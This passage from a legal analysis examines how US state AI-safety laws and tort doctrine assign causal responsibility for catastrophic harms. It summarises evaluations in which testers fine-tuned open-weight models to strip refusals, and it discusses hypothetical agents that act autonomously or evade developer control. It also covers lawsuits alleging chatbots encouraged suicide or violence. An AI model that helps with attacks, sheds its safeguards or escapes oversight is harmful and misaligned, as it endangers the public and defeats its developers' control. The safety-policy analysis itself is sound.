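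The early drafts had no upper limit on fine-tuning either. Anyone who modified an existing model had no duties. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an explainer of an early version, says that all the requirements fell on the original developer. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticizes the bill for not drawing a reasonable line between making a derivative and training a new model. A company could have spent $80 million retraining someone else's model and claimed it had only made a derivative. The June and August thresholds were meant to prevent this.

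By August, the sponsors held that a developer would be responsible for a modified model only if its original model had materially helped the attacker. Applying this test requires separating the original model's contribution from the modifier's. A fair way to do this is to ask what the same modification would have achieved with the best alternative starting point, such as a small free model.

Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success unaided and 10 percent with a modified copy of the developer's model.

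| | The modifier removed refusals | The modifier added rare expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with the modified copy | 10% | 10% |
| Chance with a small free model, modified in the same way | 3% | 9% |
| Difference the developer's model made | 7 points | 1 point |

In the first column the developer's model materially helped, but in the second nearly all the help came from the expert's data. Comparing the modified copy only with the 2 percent figure would wrongly attribute the expert's contribution to the developer's model.

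The March draft would often have led to the same results, since its comparison also assumed that small models were still available. The results could differ if the only good alternative was a rival's covered model. A developer could cite that model as an alternative under the August version, at least if the court used a but-for test, but not under the March draft.

The larger change was in what a developer had to predict. In March, the positive safety determination required a developer to reasonably rule out any hazardous capability that experts might ever elicit from its model. In August, the developer had to take reasonable care over the risk from modified copies, and a harm counted against it only if the harm could be traced to the developer's own conduct.

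### Models combined with other software

People usually use a model with other software. A company may connect one to a database, a web browser or a program that controls laboratory equipment, any of which can do damage that the model alone could not. SB 1047 excluded harms from such a combination unless the covered model materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to cause or materially enable them.

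Suppose a group uses a specialized program to design a toxin and a chatbot to format the results. The program could have enabled the harm just as well without the formatting, so the exclusion applies. Now suppose only a trained chemist can operate the program, and a beginner has the chatbot operate it. The program's functions are the same, but it can now enable a beginner to do what only chemists could do with it before. The chatbot has contributed materially to the program's ability to enable the harm, so the exclusion should not apply.

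Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software, are usually like the second example. A network scanner finds open connections but doesn't choose which to attack. If a model chooses the targets and runs the scanner, it supplies most of what makes the scanner dangerous, even though the scanner is the program that connects to the victim's network.

The wording fails when the other software is harmless. Suppose a firm sells the chatbot together with a spelling checker, and the chatbot gives the man his missing step. The chatbot contributed nothing to the spelling checker's ability to cause mass casualties, because the spelling checker has no such ability. Read literally, the clause excludes the attack. A court would have had to hold that the clause applies only when the model is a minor partner in the combination.

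The July text of the FRONTIER Act bill avoids this. The U.S. House version excludes harm from a combination if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm." Because this wording concerns the harm itself, adding a spelling checker doesn't affect whether the exclusion applies. The case of the beginner and the toxin program is also clearer, since nobody has to decide whether making a program easier to use increases its "ability."

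### Whether developers can foresee modifications

Defenders of open models objected that a developer cannot foresee everything other people will do to its model. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned of unintended consequences for open-source models, including possible liability for the original developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024). The objection is strongest after release, when the company can no longer fix or withdraw other people's copies and someone may later invent a new way to modify the model.

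But SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, not to foresee every modification. The most worrying modification, removing a model's refusals, is also the easiest to predict, because people have been doing it to open models for years. A developer can test this itself before release, usually with more skill and computing power than an attacker has. If the results are alarming, it can keep the weights private and offer the model as a service.

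The objection is therefore a good argument against making developers pay for any harm that a modified copy does, which the bill did not require, but it is a weak argument against making them test. It also supports caution somewhat, because a company that can neither predict how people will change a model nor take it back has more reason to find out what the model can do before publishing it. But more caution would keep some useful models private, and researchers and small companies would lose the freedom to study and adapt them.

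### Tests of modified open-weight models

OpenAI carried out a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but below $10 million. Such an attacker would not have become a developer under SB 1047. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it provides "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors," a causal test much like those in the bills.

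| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on stages of a biological attack | Worse | Level, within the margin of error, with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
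| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |

On simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not advance it much.

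The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its open rivals, because the researchers modified only their own model and the rivals might have scored higher after the same treatment. But the researchers acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, a precaution that someone who downloads the model cannot simply switch off. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and which OpenAI trained without this cut. The result is discouraging for developers who hope to make open models safe before release.

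Wallace and colleagues also warned that relying only on comparisons with existing models could let the ratchet operate across a series of open releases. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little concerns the model's effect given what was already available. The finding that it stayed below the High threshold addresses a different causal question and is more reassuring.

Both findings are from 2025, and open models have improved a lot since. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On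 long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the main simulated attack.

The institute had seen an especially large jump in two closed models that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models lagged by four to seven months, they would catch up with these two between August and November, but the institute cautioned that its results could not be used to predict this.

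Tests of another open model suggested that open models lagged further behind on the hardest skills. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

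These two assessments are not worst-case estimates. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models it tested in July, and says that it probably understated their abilities slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that even the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about worst-case risk. A developer of an open model can therefore show that it looked hard for dangerous modifications, as a duty of reasonable care requires, but not that none exist, which is close to what the March 2024 draft would have required.

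### Distillation, cumulative computing and "substantial modification"

SB 1047 counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives, so it largely did not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output. The small model has its own weights, so it is not a copy, but it can learn many of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered some of these models. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) counts a model as a frontier model if someone distilled it from a larger frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing. The smaller model must also have "similar or equivalent capabilities," so a narrow model that learned only the larger one's knowledge of chemistry might not be covered, although it could be just as useful to the man in the railway station.

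A distilled model that met the $5 million minimum was a frontier model, but the act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. If a company spent $150 million on a frontier model and $6 million on distilling it, both models were covered, but a start-up that distilled the same model for $6 million had no duties.

The act had no separate category for fine-tuned copies, so it avoided SB 1047's gap. Harm from the hobbyist's $200 version would have counted if the original developer's release of its model had materially enabled that harm. The developer's protocol also had to cover the danger that people would modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. A developer could hand over its duties by transferring all its intellectual property rights to someone else, but publishing weights under an open license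 would not normally transfer all those rights.

Under California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill, a developer adds the computing power used in original training to that used in any later fine-tuning and compares the total with 10^26 operations. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that neither stage counted, because the second would have been fine-tuning of a model that was never covered.

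The law is less clear when different companies carry out the two stages. If the hobbyist's starting model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, the total for the $200 version is above the threshold, but the hobbyist did almost none of the computing. The FRONTIER Act bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" enough computing power, which most naturally refers to the entity's own computing. On that reading, none of the four fine-tunes discussed earlier would make the fine-tuner a frontier developer, since even the largest used only 4 × 10^25 operations. If the original developer's computing also counts, all four would. The hobbyist would still not have the main duties, which apply to companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending.

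The FRONTIER Act bill also uses the term "substantial modification," but defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, allowing users to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. A company that has offered a model only as a chatbot and then publishes the weights has therefore made a substantial modification, even if the weights are unchanged. This is sensible because publishing the weights lets people outside the company make other changes to the model.

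The definition of "substantial modification" fits badly elsewhere in the bill. Developers must add up the computing power used for substantial modifications as well as fine-tuning, but a change in deployment such as publishing weights uses hardly any. The definition is also partly circular, since a change is substantial if it requires a risk assessment, and developers need to know whether it is substantial to decide what they must assess and disclose. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write criteria. Those criteria would need to cover the hobbyist's case, because a stranger's dangerous fine-tune does not change how the developer deploys its model and so would not by itself count as a substantial modification.

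## Harm carried out by another person

In most misuse scenarios, a person uses a model's help to commit a crime, so the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible for any resulting deaths. New York's legislature addressed this argument in a clause of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. On one reading, the clause would have excluded nearly every attack the act was meant to prevent.

### Enabling torts

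A person can be careless by making it easier for somebody else to do harm. For example, a car owner lends the keys to a drunk friend, or a landlord leaves a street door broken in a building where intruders have already attacked tenants. Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, called such cases "enabling torts" in a 1999 article. The victim often sues the enabler because the person who did the harm has no money or has disappeared.

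An unforeseeable crime by another person can be a superseding cause, which ends the enabler's liability, but a crime does not count as one if the enabler was careless in failing to guard against it. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from a poorly secured laboratory and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and suffered burns. The school authorities were still liable despite the theft, because the risk of theft by students was the reason for locking up the chemicals.

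Courts have been more lenient towards companies that sell ordinary products. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because such a bomb was so hard to make that very few people could have done it. This reasoning would help the developer of a chatbot that only repeats textbook chemistry, but it would count against the developer of one that coaches beginners through the difficult steps, because that chatbot removes the difficulty the court relied on.

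New York's highest court also ruled for handgun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), holding that they owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because so many other people stood between the makers and the shooters. A company that runs its own chatbot deals with the attacker directly and can refuse to answer. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like the gun makers, since it has no contact with most of the people who use the model.

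### The intervening-actor clause

The version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both houses passed defined critical harm using SB 1047's phrase "caused or materially enabled". The phrase linked the harm to what a large developer did with its model, such as releasing it. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

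The definition ended with a clause about harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor." Such harm did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless it met all these conditions:

- the activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities;
- the conduct "could have been reasonably prevented or mitigated" by a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

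The substantial factor condition gave courts a familiar test to use alongside the undefined term "materially enabled." The prevention condition was more unusual because it made the definition of the harm depend partly on what the developer could have done about it.

Suppose the attack at the railway station had killed 120 people, enough to meet New York's threshold of 100. The man used a trick nobody had seen before to get the missing step from a chatbot, and no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. The deaths would not be a critical harm, even though the chatbot made them possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary that strongly supports the bill, reads the combined conditions as a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up."

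That rule is sensible for deciding whom to punish, but the same definition also determined what developers had to report. They had 72 hours to disclose any "known incidence of critical harm." A developer that believed it could not have prevented the attack could argue that there was no critical harm to report, even though other companies most urgently need to hear about methods that defeat good safeguards. The developer might still have had to report the attack as unauthorized use of its model, but only if the attack was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

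The condition could also have helped the developers of the most dangerous models. If no safeguard can contain a model, the only way to prevent an attack is to keep the model private, and the clause did not list that option. The best reply is that safety protocols ordinarily include refusing to release a model that fails its tests. A court would probably have accepted this, because the act separately barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

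Under the text of this condition, an attack counted only if it could have been reasonably prevented. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, which the Future of Privacy Forum published before the governor signed the bill, describes the condition as requiring the opposite, that the harm could *not* have been reasonably prevented.

### The test in the first printed version

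The first print of the New York bill, dated March 27, 2025, had a simpler test. It counted harm by another person if the developer's activities "made it substantially easier or more likely for the actor to inflict such harm." It did not require that person's actions to be foreseeable or preventable.

This is a test of counterfactual uplift, much like the one in the early drafts of SB 1047. It covered models that save an attacker months of work and models that improve the attacker's chances of success. But the drafters did not specify a baseline, so a developer could have argued that its model made no difference because a rival's model offered the same help.

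The bill went through two more prints, which PolicyRisk's tracking page, *New York S 6953*, dates to June 3 and June 9. The new conditions were in the June 9 print, which the legislature passed three days later.

### An attack with a one in 10,000 chance

Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use its model to release a virus that kills a million people. The average toll is 100 deaths a year. Most people would want a company to take even expensive precautions against such a risk.

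If "probable" means "more likely than not," the attack is not a probable consequence of releasing the model. At one chance in 10,000 a year, an attack would become more likely than not only after about 6,900 years. The million deaths would therefore not be a critical harm, and the ban on releasing a model that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" would not apply to them.

Under this reading, a low probability counts twice. The words "unreasonable risk" already require the developer to weigh how likely an attack is against how bad it would be. If an attack must also be likely to count as a critical harm, unlikely attacks are excluded before the developer weighs their severity. For attacks by people, the ban would then stop a release only if the developer expected its model to lead to a mass-casualty attack.

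The result could also depend on whether a court looked at one attacker or all of them. If 7,000 people each try an attack with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 percent. But the clause referred to "the intervening human actor's conduct," in the singular. If that means the particular person whose attack succeeded, his success was improbable, even though it was about as likely as not that someone would succeed.

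On the other reading, a probable consequence is the kind of event a careful developer would expect and guard against, however rarely it happens. A biological attack would qualify because large developers know people may misuse their models in this way. The one in 10,000 chance would matter only for deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

### Which reading is better

One argument for reading "probable" as "likely" is that, in ordinary English, a one in 10,000 chance is not probable. The legislature also wrote "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence," and if any foreseeable kind of attack were enough, the word "probable" would add almost nothing. The act required developers to describe in detail how they tested whether people could misuse their models, so they could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. The change from the March wording also suggests that the legislature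 wanted a narrower test. Gluck's comparison describes "probable consequence" as part of a heightened threshold for liability.

The argument for the broader reading is that "probable consequence" is an old legal phrase. In *Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway v. Kellogg* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court described the injury a careless defendant must pay for as the "natural and probable consequence" of the carelessness, one the defendant ought to have foreseen. Courts using this formula don't usually ask whether the odds were above one half. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had missed his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, where the impact threw boiling enamel over a worker. New York's highest court let the worker recover from the contractor, which had not put up a proper barrier. The accident was unlikely, but the purpose of a barrier was to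 keep cars out of the site.

The structure of the act also supports the broader reading. An attack with a chemical or biological weapon nearly always involves a human attacker and is nearly always unlikely. If the clause excluded unlikely attacks, the weapons half of the definition would have had almost no effect, and courts avoid readings with that result.

The broader reading is therefore better, mainly because the strict one defeats the purpose of the act. The broader reading makes the word "probable" nearly redundant, but that is a smaller defect than excluding catastrophes from a safety law because they are rare. The ambiguity was still a problem, because developers would have applied the definition themselves before each release, and a developer that preferred the strict reading would have had a respectable argument for it.

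The March and June tests give different results in these cases:

| Attack by a person | March 2025 test | June 2025 test, if "probable" means likely | June 2025 test, if it means the kind of event to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and ordinary safeguards would have stopped the attacker | Probably counts | Does not count | Counts |
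| Two companies' chatbots give the attacker the same step | Probably does not count for either company | Does not count unless the attack was likely | Depends on whose safeguards the court considers |
| A new trick defeats the best available safeguards | Counts if the help was substantial | Does not count | Does not count |

The case of the two chatbots is uncertain because the conditions in the June test conflict. Both companies' help can be a substantial factor, but neither could have prevented the attack alone, since the man would have used the other chatbot. The legislature did not specify who had to be able to prevent the attack, so a court could have considered what both companies could have done together. That would be sensible, because otherwise each company could avoid responsibility by pointing to the other's bad safeguards.

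### How New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York governors can sign a bill in exchange for a second bill that changes it. The second bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the entire June text. The new definition uses "materially contribute" and has no separate test for harm by another person. Hochul signed the second bill on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

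Hochul's stated reasons were general. Her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." That objection would fit "probable consequence" well, but she did not mention the clause. The clause probably disappeared because of how the two sides negotiated. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed a text that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then bargained to restore some of their own provisions. SB 53 has no clause about intervening actors, and legislators who wanted a stronger law had little reason to ask for one.

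Removing the clause widened the definition, as Gluck noted in a later version of the comparison. But the amendments also removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the wider definition now triggers much lighter duties. A developer only has to assess the one-in-10,000 attack and describe how it handles such risks.

The amended act preserves developers' right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The June text already had a nearly identical sentence, although Berman and Oberfield present the provision as something the governor obtained. It allows a developer to make the argument but doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed. The provision matters little under the act itself, because the Attorney General can seek penalties only for failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident,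 and an attacker's guilt doesn't excuse those failures.

### The defense that the AI acted alone

When a model does the damage itself, there may be no human attacker to blame. If an AI agent shuts down a power grid without being told to, its developer might argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred this defense since January 2026. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, as Chapter 672 of that year's laws.

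*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published on Public.Law, covers suits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

The problem was mostly hypothetical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledges in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis for a June hearing, that no defendant had ever won with this defense. Its one example is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told passenger Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

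The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still present opposing evidence. The Senate clarified the point on September 2, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature. The final text expressly preserves other defenses, including "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability," and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity."

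After the power grid failure, the developer therefore cannot defend itself just by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, that better testing would not have revealed the danger, or that the power company had left its network unprotected. The first of these arguments is hard to separate from the forbidden defense, because an agent's independence is often the reason nobody foresaw its behavior. The same evidence may therefore support both. Judges will have to tell juries that they may use this evidence to decide whether the developer was careless, but not to treat the agent as a separate wrongdoer.

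A developer might also try to revive the defense by calling the agent an "entity" that shares the fault, as Air Canada did. A court would almost certainly reject this, because the exception for entities that share fault would then cancel the rule against the defense.

AB 316 does not affect the gas attack case, because the chatbot's developer would blame the man, which the law allows. Blaming him could greatly reduce the damages the developer owes. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75 percent of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim. The court held that the bar owed only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a victim of the gas attack has $1 million in medical costs and lost wages and $4 million in damages for pain and suffering. If a jury finds the developer 20 percent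 at fault for negligence, the developer could owe the full $1 million but only $800,000 for pain and suffering.

AB 316 also does not change SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. AB 316 applies when a plaintiff sues over an injury, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow safety plans.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would go much further. It would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system causes an injury through conduct that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a person did it. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation. The bill excludes conduct that the user intended, so it would cover an agent that shuts down the power grid on its own but not a chatbot that helps a willing attacker.

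### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided

Several courts are considering whether a chatbot's developer is responsible for what a user did. As of early December 2026, none appears to have ruled after a trial on whether a chatbot caused a death.

In the best-known early case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the chatbot's role in the death against everything else in the boy's life.

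Families who blame ChatGPT for suicides and self-harm have since taken their claims to court in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. As in the gas attack, a person carried out the final act, but here that person was also the victim. Courts have their own rules about when a suicide breaks the chain of causation, so a ruling for the families would not establish that developers are liable for murders.

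A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is a closer match because the ChatGPT user attacked other people. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the court agrees that OpenAI had no such duty, it can dismiss the suit without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

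Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate suits that share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. Their complaints describe cases in which the chatbot allegedly assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. But a state that sues over misleading claims can often win without proving that the product caused a particular injury, so these suits might reveal little about causation even if the states win.

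The evidence in these suits may be useful even before any verdict is reached, because chat histories can show whether a user already had a plan, what the chatbot added, and whether the user acted on it soon afterwards.

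## The “materially contribute” test in laws enacted since 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its causal phrase is "materially contribute," which New York and Illinois have since adopted along with the definition around it. In AGORA's copy of the California law, the definition of catastrophic risk has these parts:

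| Part | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | "a foreseeable and material risk" | Excludes surprises and very small dangers |
| The developer's activity | "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" | Any one of the four is enough |
| The causal link | "will materially contribute" | Requires a real share in the harm |
| The loss | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Either threshold is enough |
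| The event | "a single incident" | Separate attacks do not add up |
| The model's behavior | "a frontier model doing any of the following" | Limits the definition to three kinds of conduct |

The three kinds of conduct are:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to somebody who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
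- evading the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 21 is large enough. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an attack that injures 40 people and does $900 million in damage meets neither. If a chatbot gives the same missing step to three unconnected men and each kills 30 people, no single incident is large enough, even though 90 people die in total.

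The list of conduct also leaves gaps. SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave harms. SB 53 does not, so it doesn't cover expert help with a conventional truck bomb, regardless of how many people the bomb kills. SB 1047 also included conduct by a model that would be grossly negligent if a person did it. SB 53 does not list manslaughter, so an AI system that carelessly switches off a hospital's ventilators probably falls outside the definition unless it was also evading control.

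Another weakness of the second item is that it does not specify whose oversight matters. If a criminal watches his AI agent break into a power company's network and corrects it as it goes, the attack has meaningful human oversight, but almost certainly not the kind the drafters intended.

### Material risk and material contribution

The definition uses "material" for the size of the risk and "materially" for the size of the contribution. A danger can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

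A catastrophic risk requires both a material risk and a material contribution from the model. If a terrorist group with its own chemists is almost certain to attack this year and uses a chatbot only to translate labels, the risk of an attack is large, but the chatbot's contribution is trivial. Another model might be able to guide a beginner through the whole process, but its safeguards fail only once in a billion attempts and few people try. Its contribution would be decisive if an attack happened, but the risk probably isn't material. A developer can reduce the risk with better safeguards, while the size of the contribution depends mostly on what the model can do.

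SB 53 does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to be material. Securities law offers a sensible answer, and it is a fair comparison because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people averages 0.06 deaths a year, while a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of one that kills a million averages 10. A test based on probability alone would wrongly rank the first risk higher, even though the second causes about 170 times as many deaths on average.

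A rare event can be foreseeable, so the word "foreseeable" avoids the difficulty raised by the "probable consequence" clause that New York dropped. A court would probably ask what a careful developer should have expected, so a company could not escape the definition by failing to look for risks. Courts usually judge foreseeability by the general kind of event, so the misuse of a chatbot for a chemical attack is foreseeable even if the attacker's particular method is not.

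### From the model to the developer's activity

The test in SB 53 is whether the developer's activity materially contributes to the harm, whereas the test in SB 1047 was whether the model caused or materially enabled it. SB 1047 addressed the developer's own conduct only in an exclusion.

Replacing "enabled" with "contribute" makes the causal link easier to establish. "Enabled" can mean "made possible," so a developer could argue that its chatbot did not enable an attack that could have succeeded without it. That argument is weaker under the new wording because help can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it, as the third goal does in a 3–0 win.

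The change of subject matters when the danger does not come from a released product. "Use" covers a company that runs an unreleased model internally, and "storage" covers one whose model weights might be stolen. SB 1047's exclusion had similar words, but its main duties before release concerned the model's capabilities. Under SB 53, a developer has to consider separately what could go wrong when it builds, stores, uses and sells a model.

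The wording may reach further than the drafters intended. The text uses the phrase "a frontier model" separately for the developer's activity and for the incident, and does not require the two to be the same model. Suppose a rival steals a company's poorly secured weights and builds its own frontier model from them, and an attacker then uses guidance from the rival's model to kill people. The first company's poor security arguably contributed to the deaths, although the attacker never used its model. A court would more naturally read both phrases as referring to one model, but the text allows the broader reading.

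Summaries of the definition often omit "materially contribute." Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a risk that the developer's use of a model "could cause" the losses, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes a risk that it "will result in" them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* keeps "materially contribute" for deaths and injuries but uses "result in" for property damage, a distinction that the statutes do not make. These paraphrases are misleading when a model is one of several causes of a disaster rather than the main one.

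### When several causes would each have been enough

Suppose three men each make a batch of poison gas, each with help from a different company's chatbot, and release the batches together in a railway station. Sixty people die from breathing the mixture, but any two batches would have killed all sixty. Each company can truthfully argue that the same people would have died without its chatbot, so no company's activity is a but-for cause of the deaths. In ordinary English, though, all three chatbots contributed to the deaths, and the contributions were not trivial, since each batch made up a third of the gas.

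The answer is the same under the English material contribution cases, because gas from three batches accumulates in the victims' lungs much as dust from two kinds of machine accumulated in the steelworker's lungs in *Bonnington*.

*Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002) dealt with a harder problem of proof. Several workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for more than one careless employer. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had started the disease, so any one employer might have contributed nothing to it. The House of Lords nevertheless allowed the claims against every employer that had materially increased the risk.

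A similar problem would arise if the man asked two companies' chatbots for his missing step, got it from both and destroyed his notes. Under *Bonnington*, neither company could be shown to have contributed, because he may have followed only the other chatbot's answer. Under *Fairchild*, showing that both companies had increased the risk would be enough.

English judges have kept the *Fairchild* rule narrow. In *Wilsher v. Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight after a hospital gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions he had could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible merely because it was a fifth possible cause. If the man might have learned his missing step from either a chatbot or a corrupt chemist, the case would look more like *Wilsher*, because the sources are so different.

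None of these decisions binds an American court, and American judges can draw on their own rules. California's special instruction for asbestos cancers asks whether a product contributed to the plaintiff's *risk* of cancer, which is similar to the test in *Fairchild*. Illinois courts ask whether conduct was "a material element and a substantial factor" in an injury, a phrase the state's supreme court used in *First Springfield Bank v. Galman* (1999).

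Copyright law has used "materially contributes" for decades, in a narrower sense. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a federal appeals court held that card companies did not materially contribute to infringement by processing payments for websites that sold stolen photographs, because the copying could continue without the payments. By that reasoning, a chatbot that keeps a terrorist group's accounts does not materially contribute to the group's attack. This seems the right result, though courts in copyright cases also consider what the defendant knew, which is not part of SB 53's definition.

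In the case of the three batches, every company's chatbot would very probably count as materially contributing. Each chatbot helped make the gas, and an American court would be reluctant to hold that nobody contributed to sixty deaths. The case of the two chatbots and the missing notes is closer. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to consider such attacks in advance, when nobody knows which chatbot an attacker will follow. A company that expects its model to supply the step in some of these attacks can identify a risk of contributing to them without relying on *Fairchild*.

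### "Expert-level assistance"

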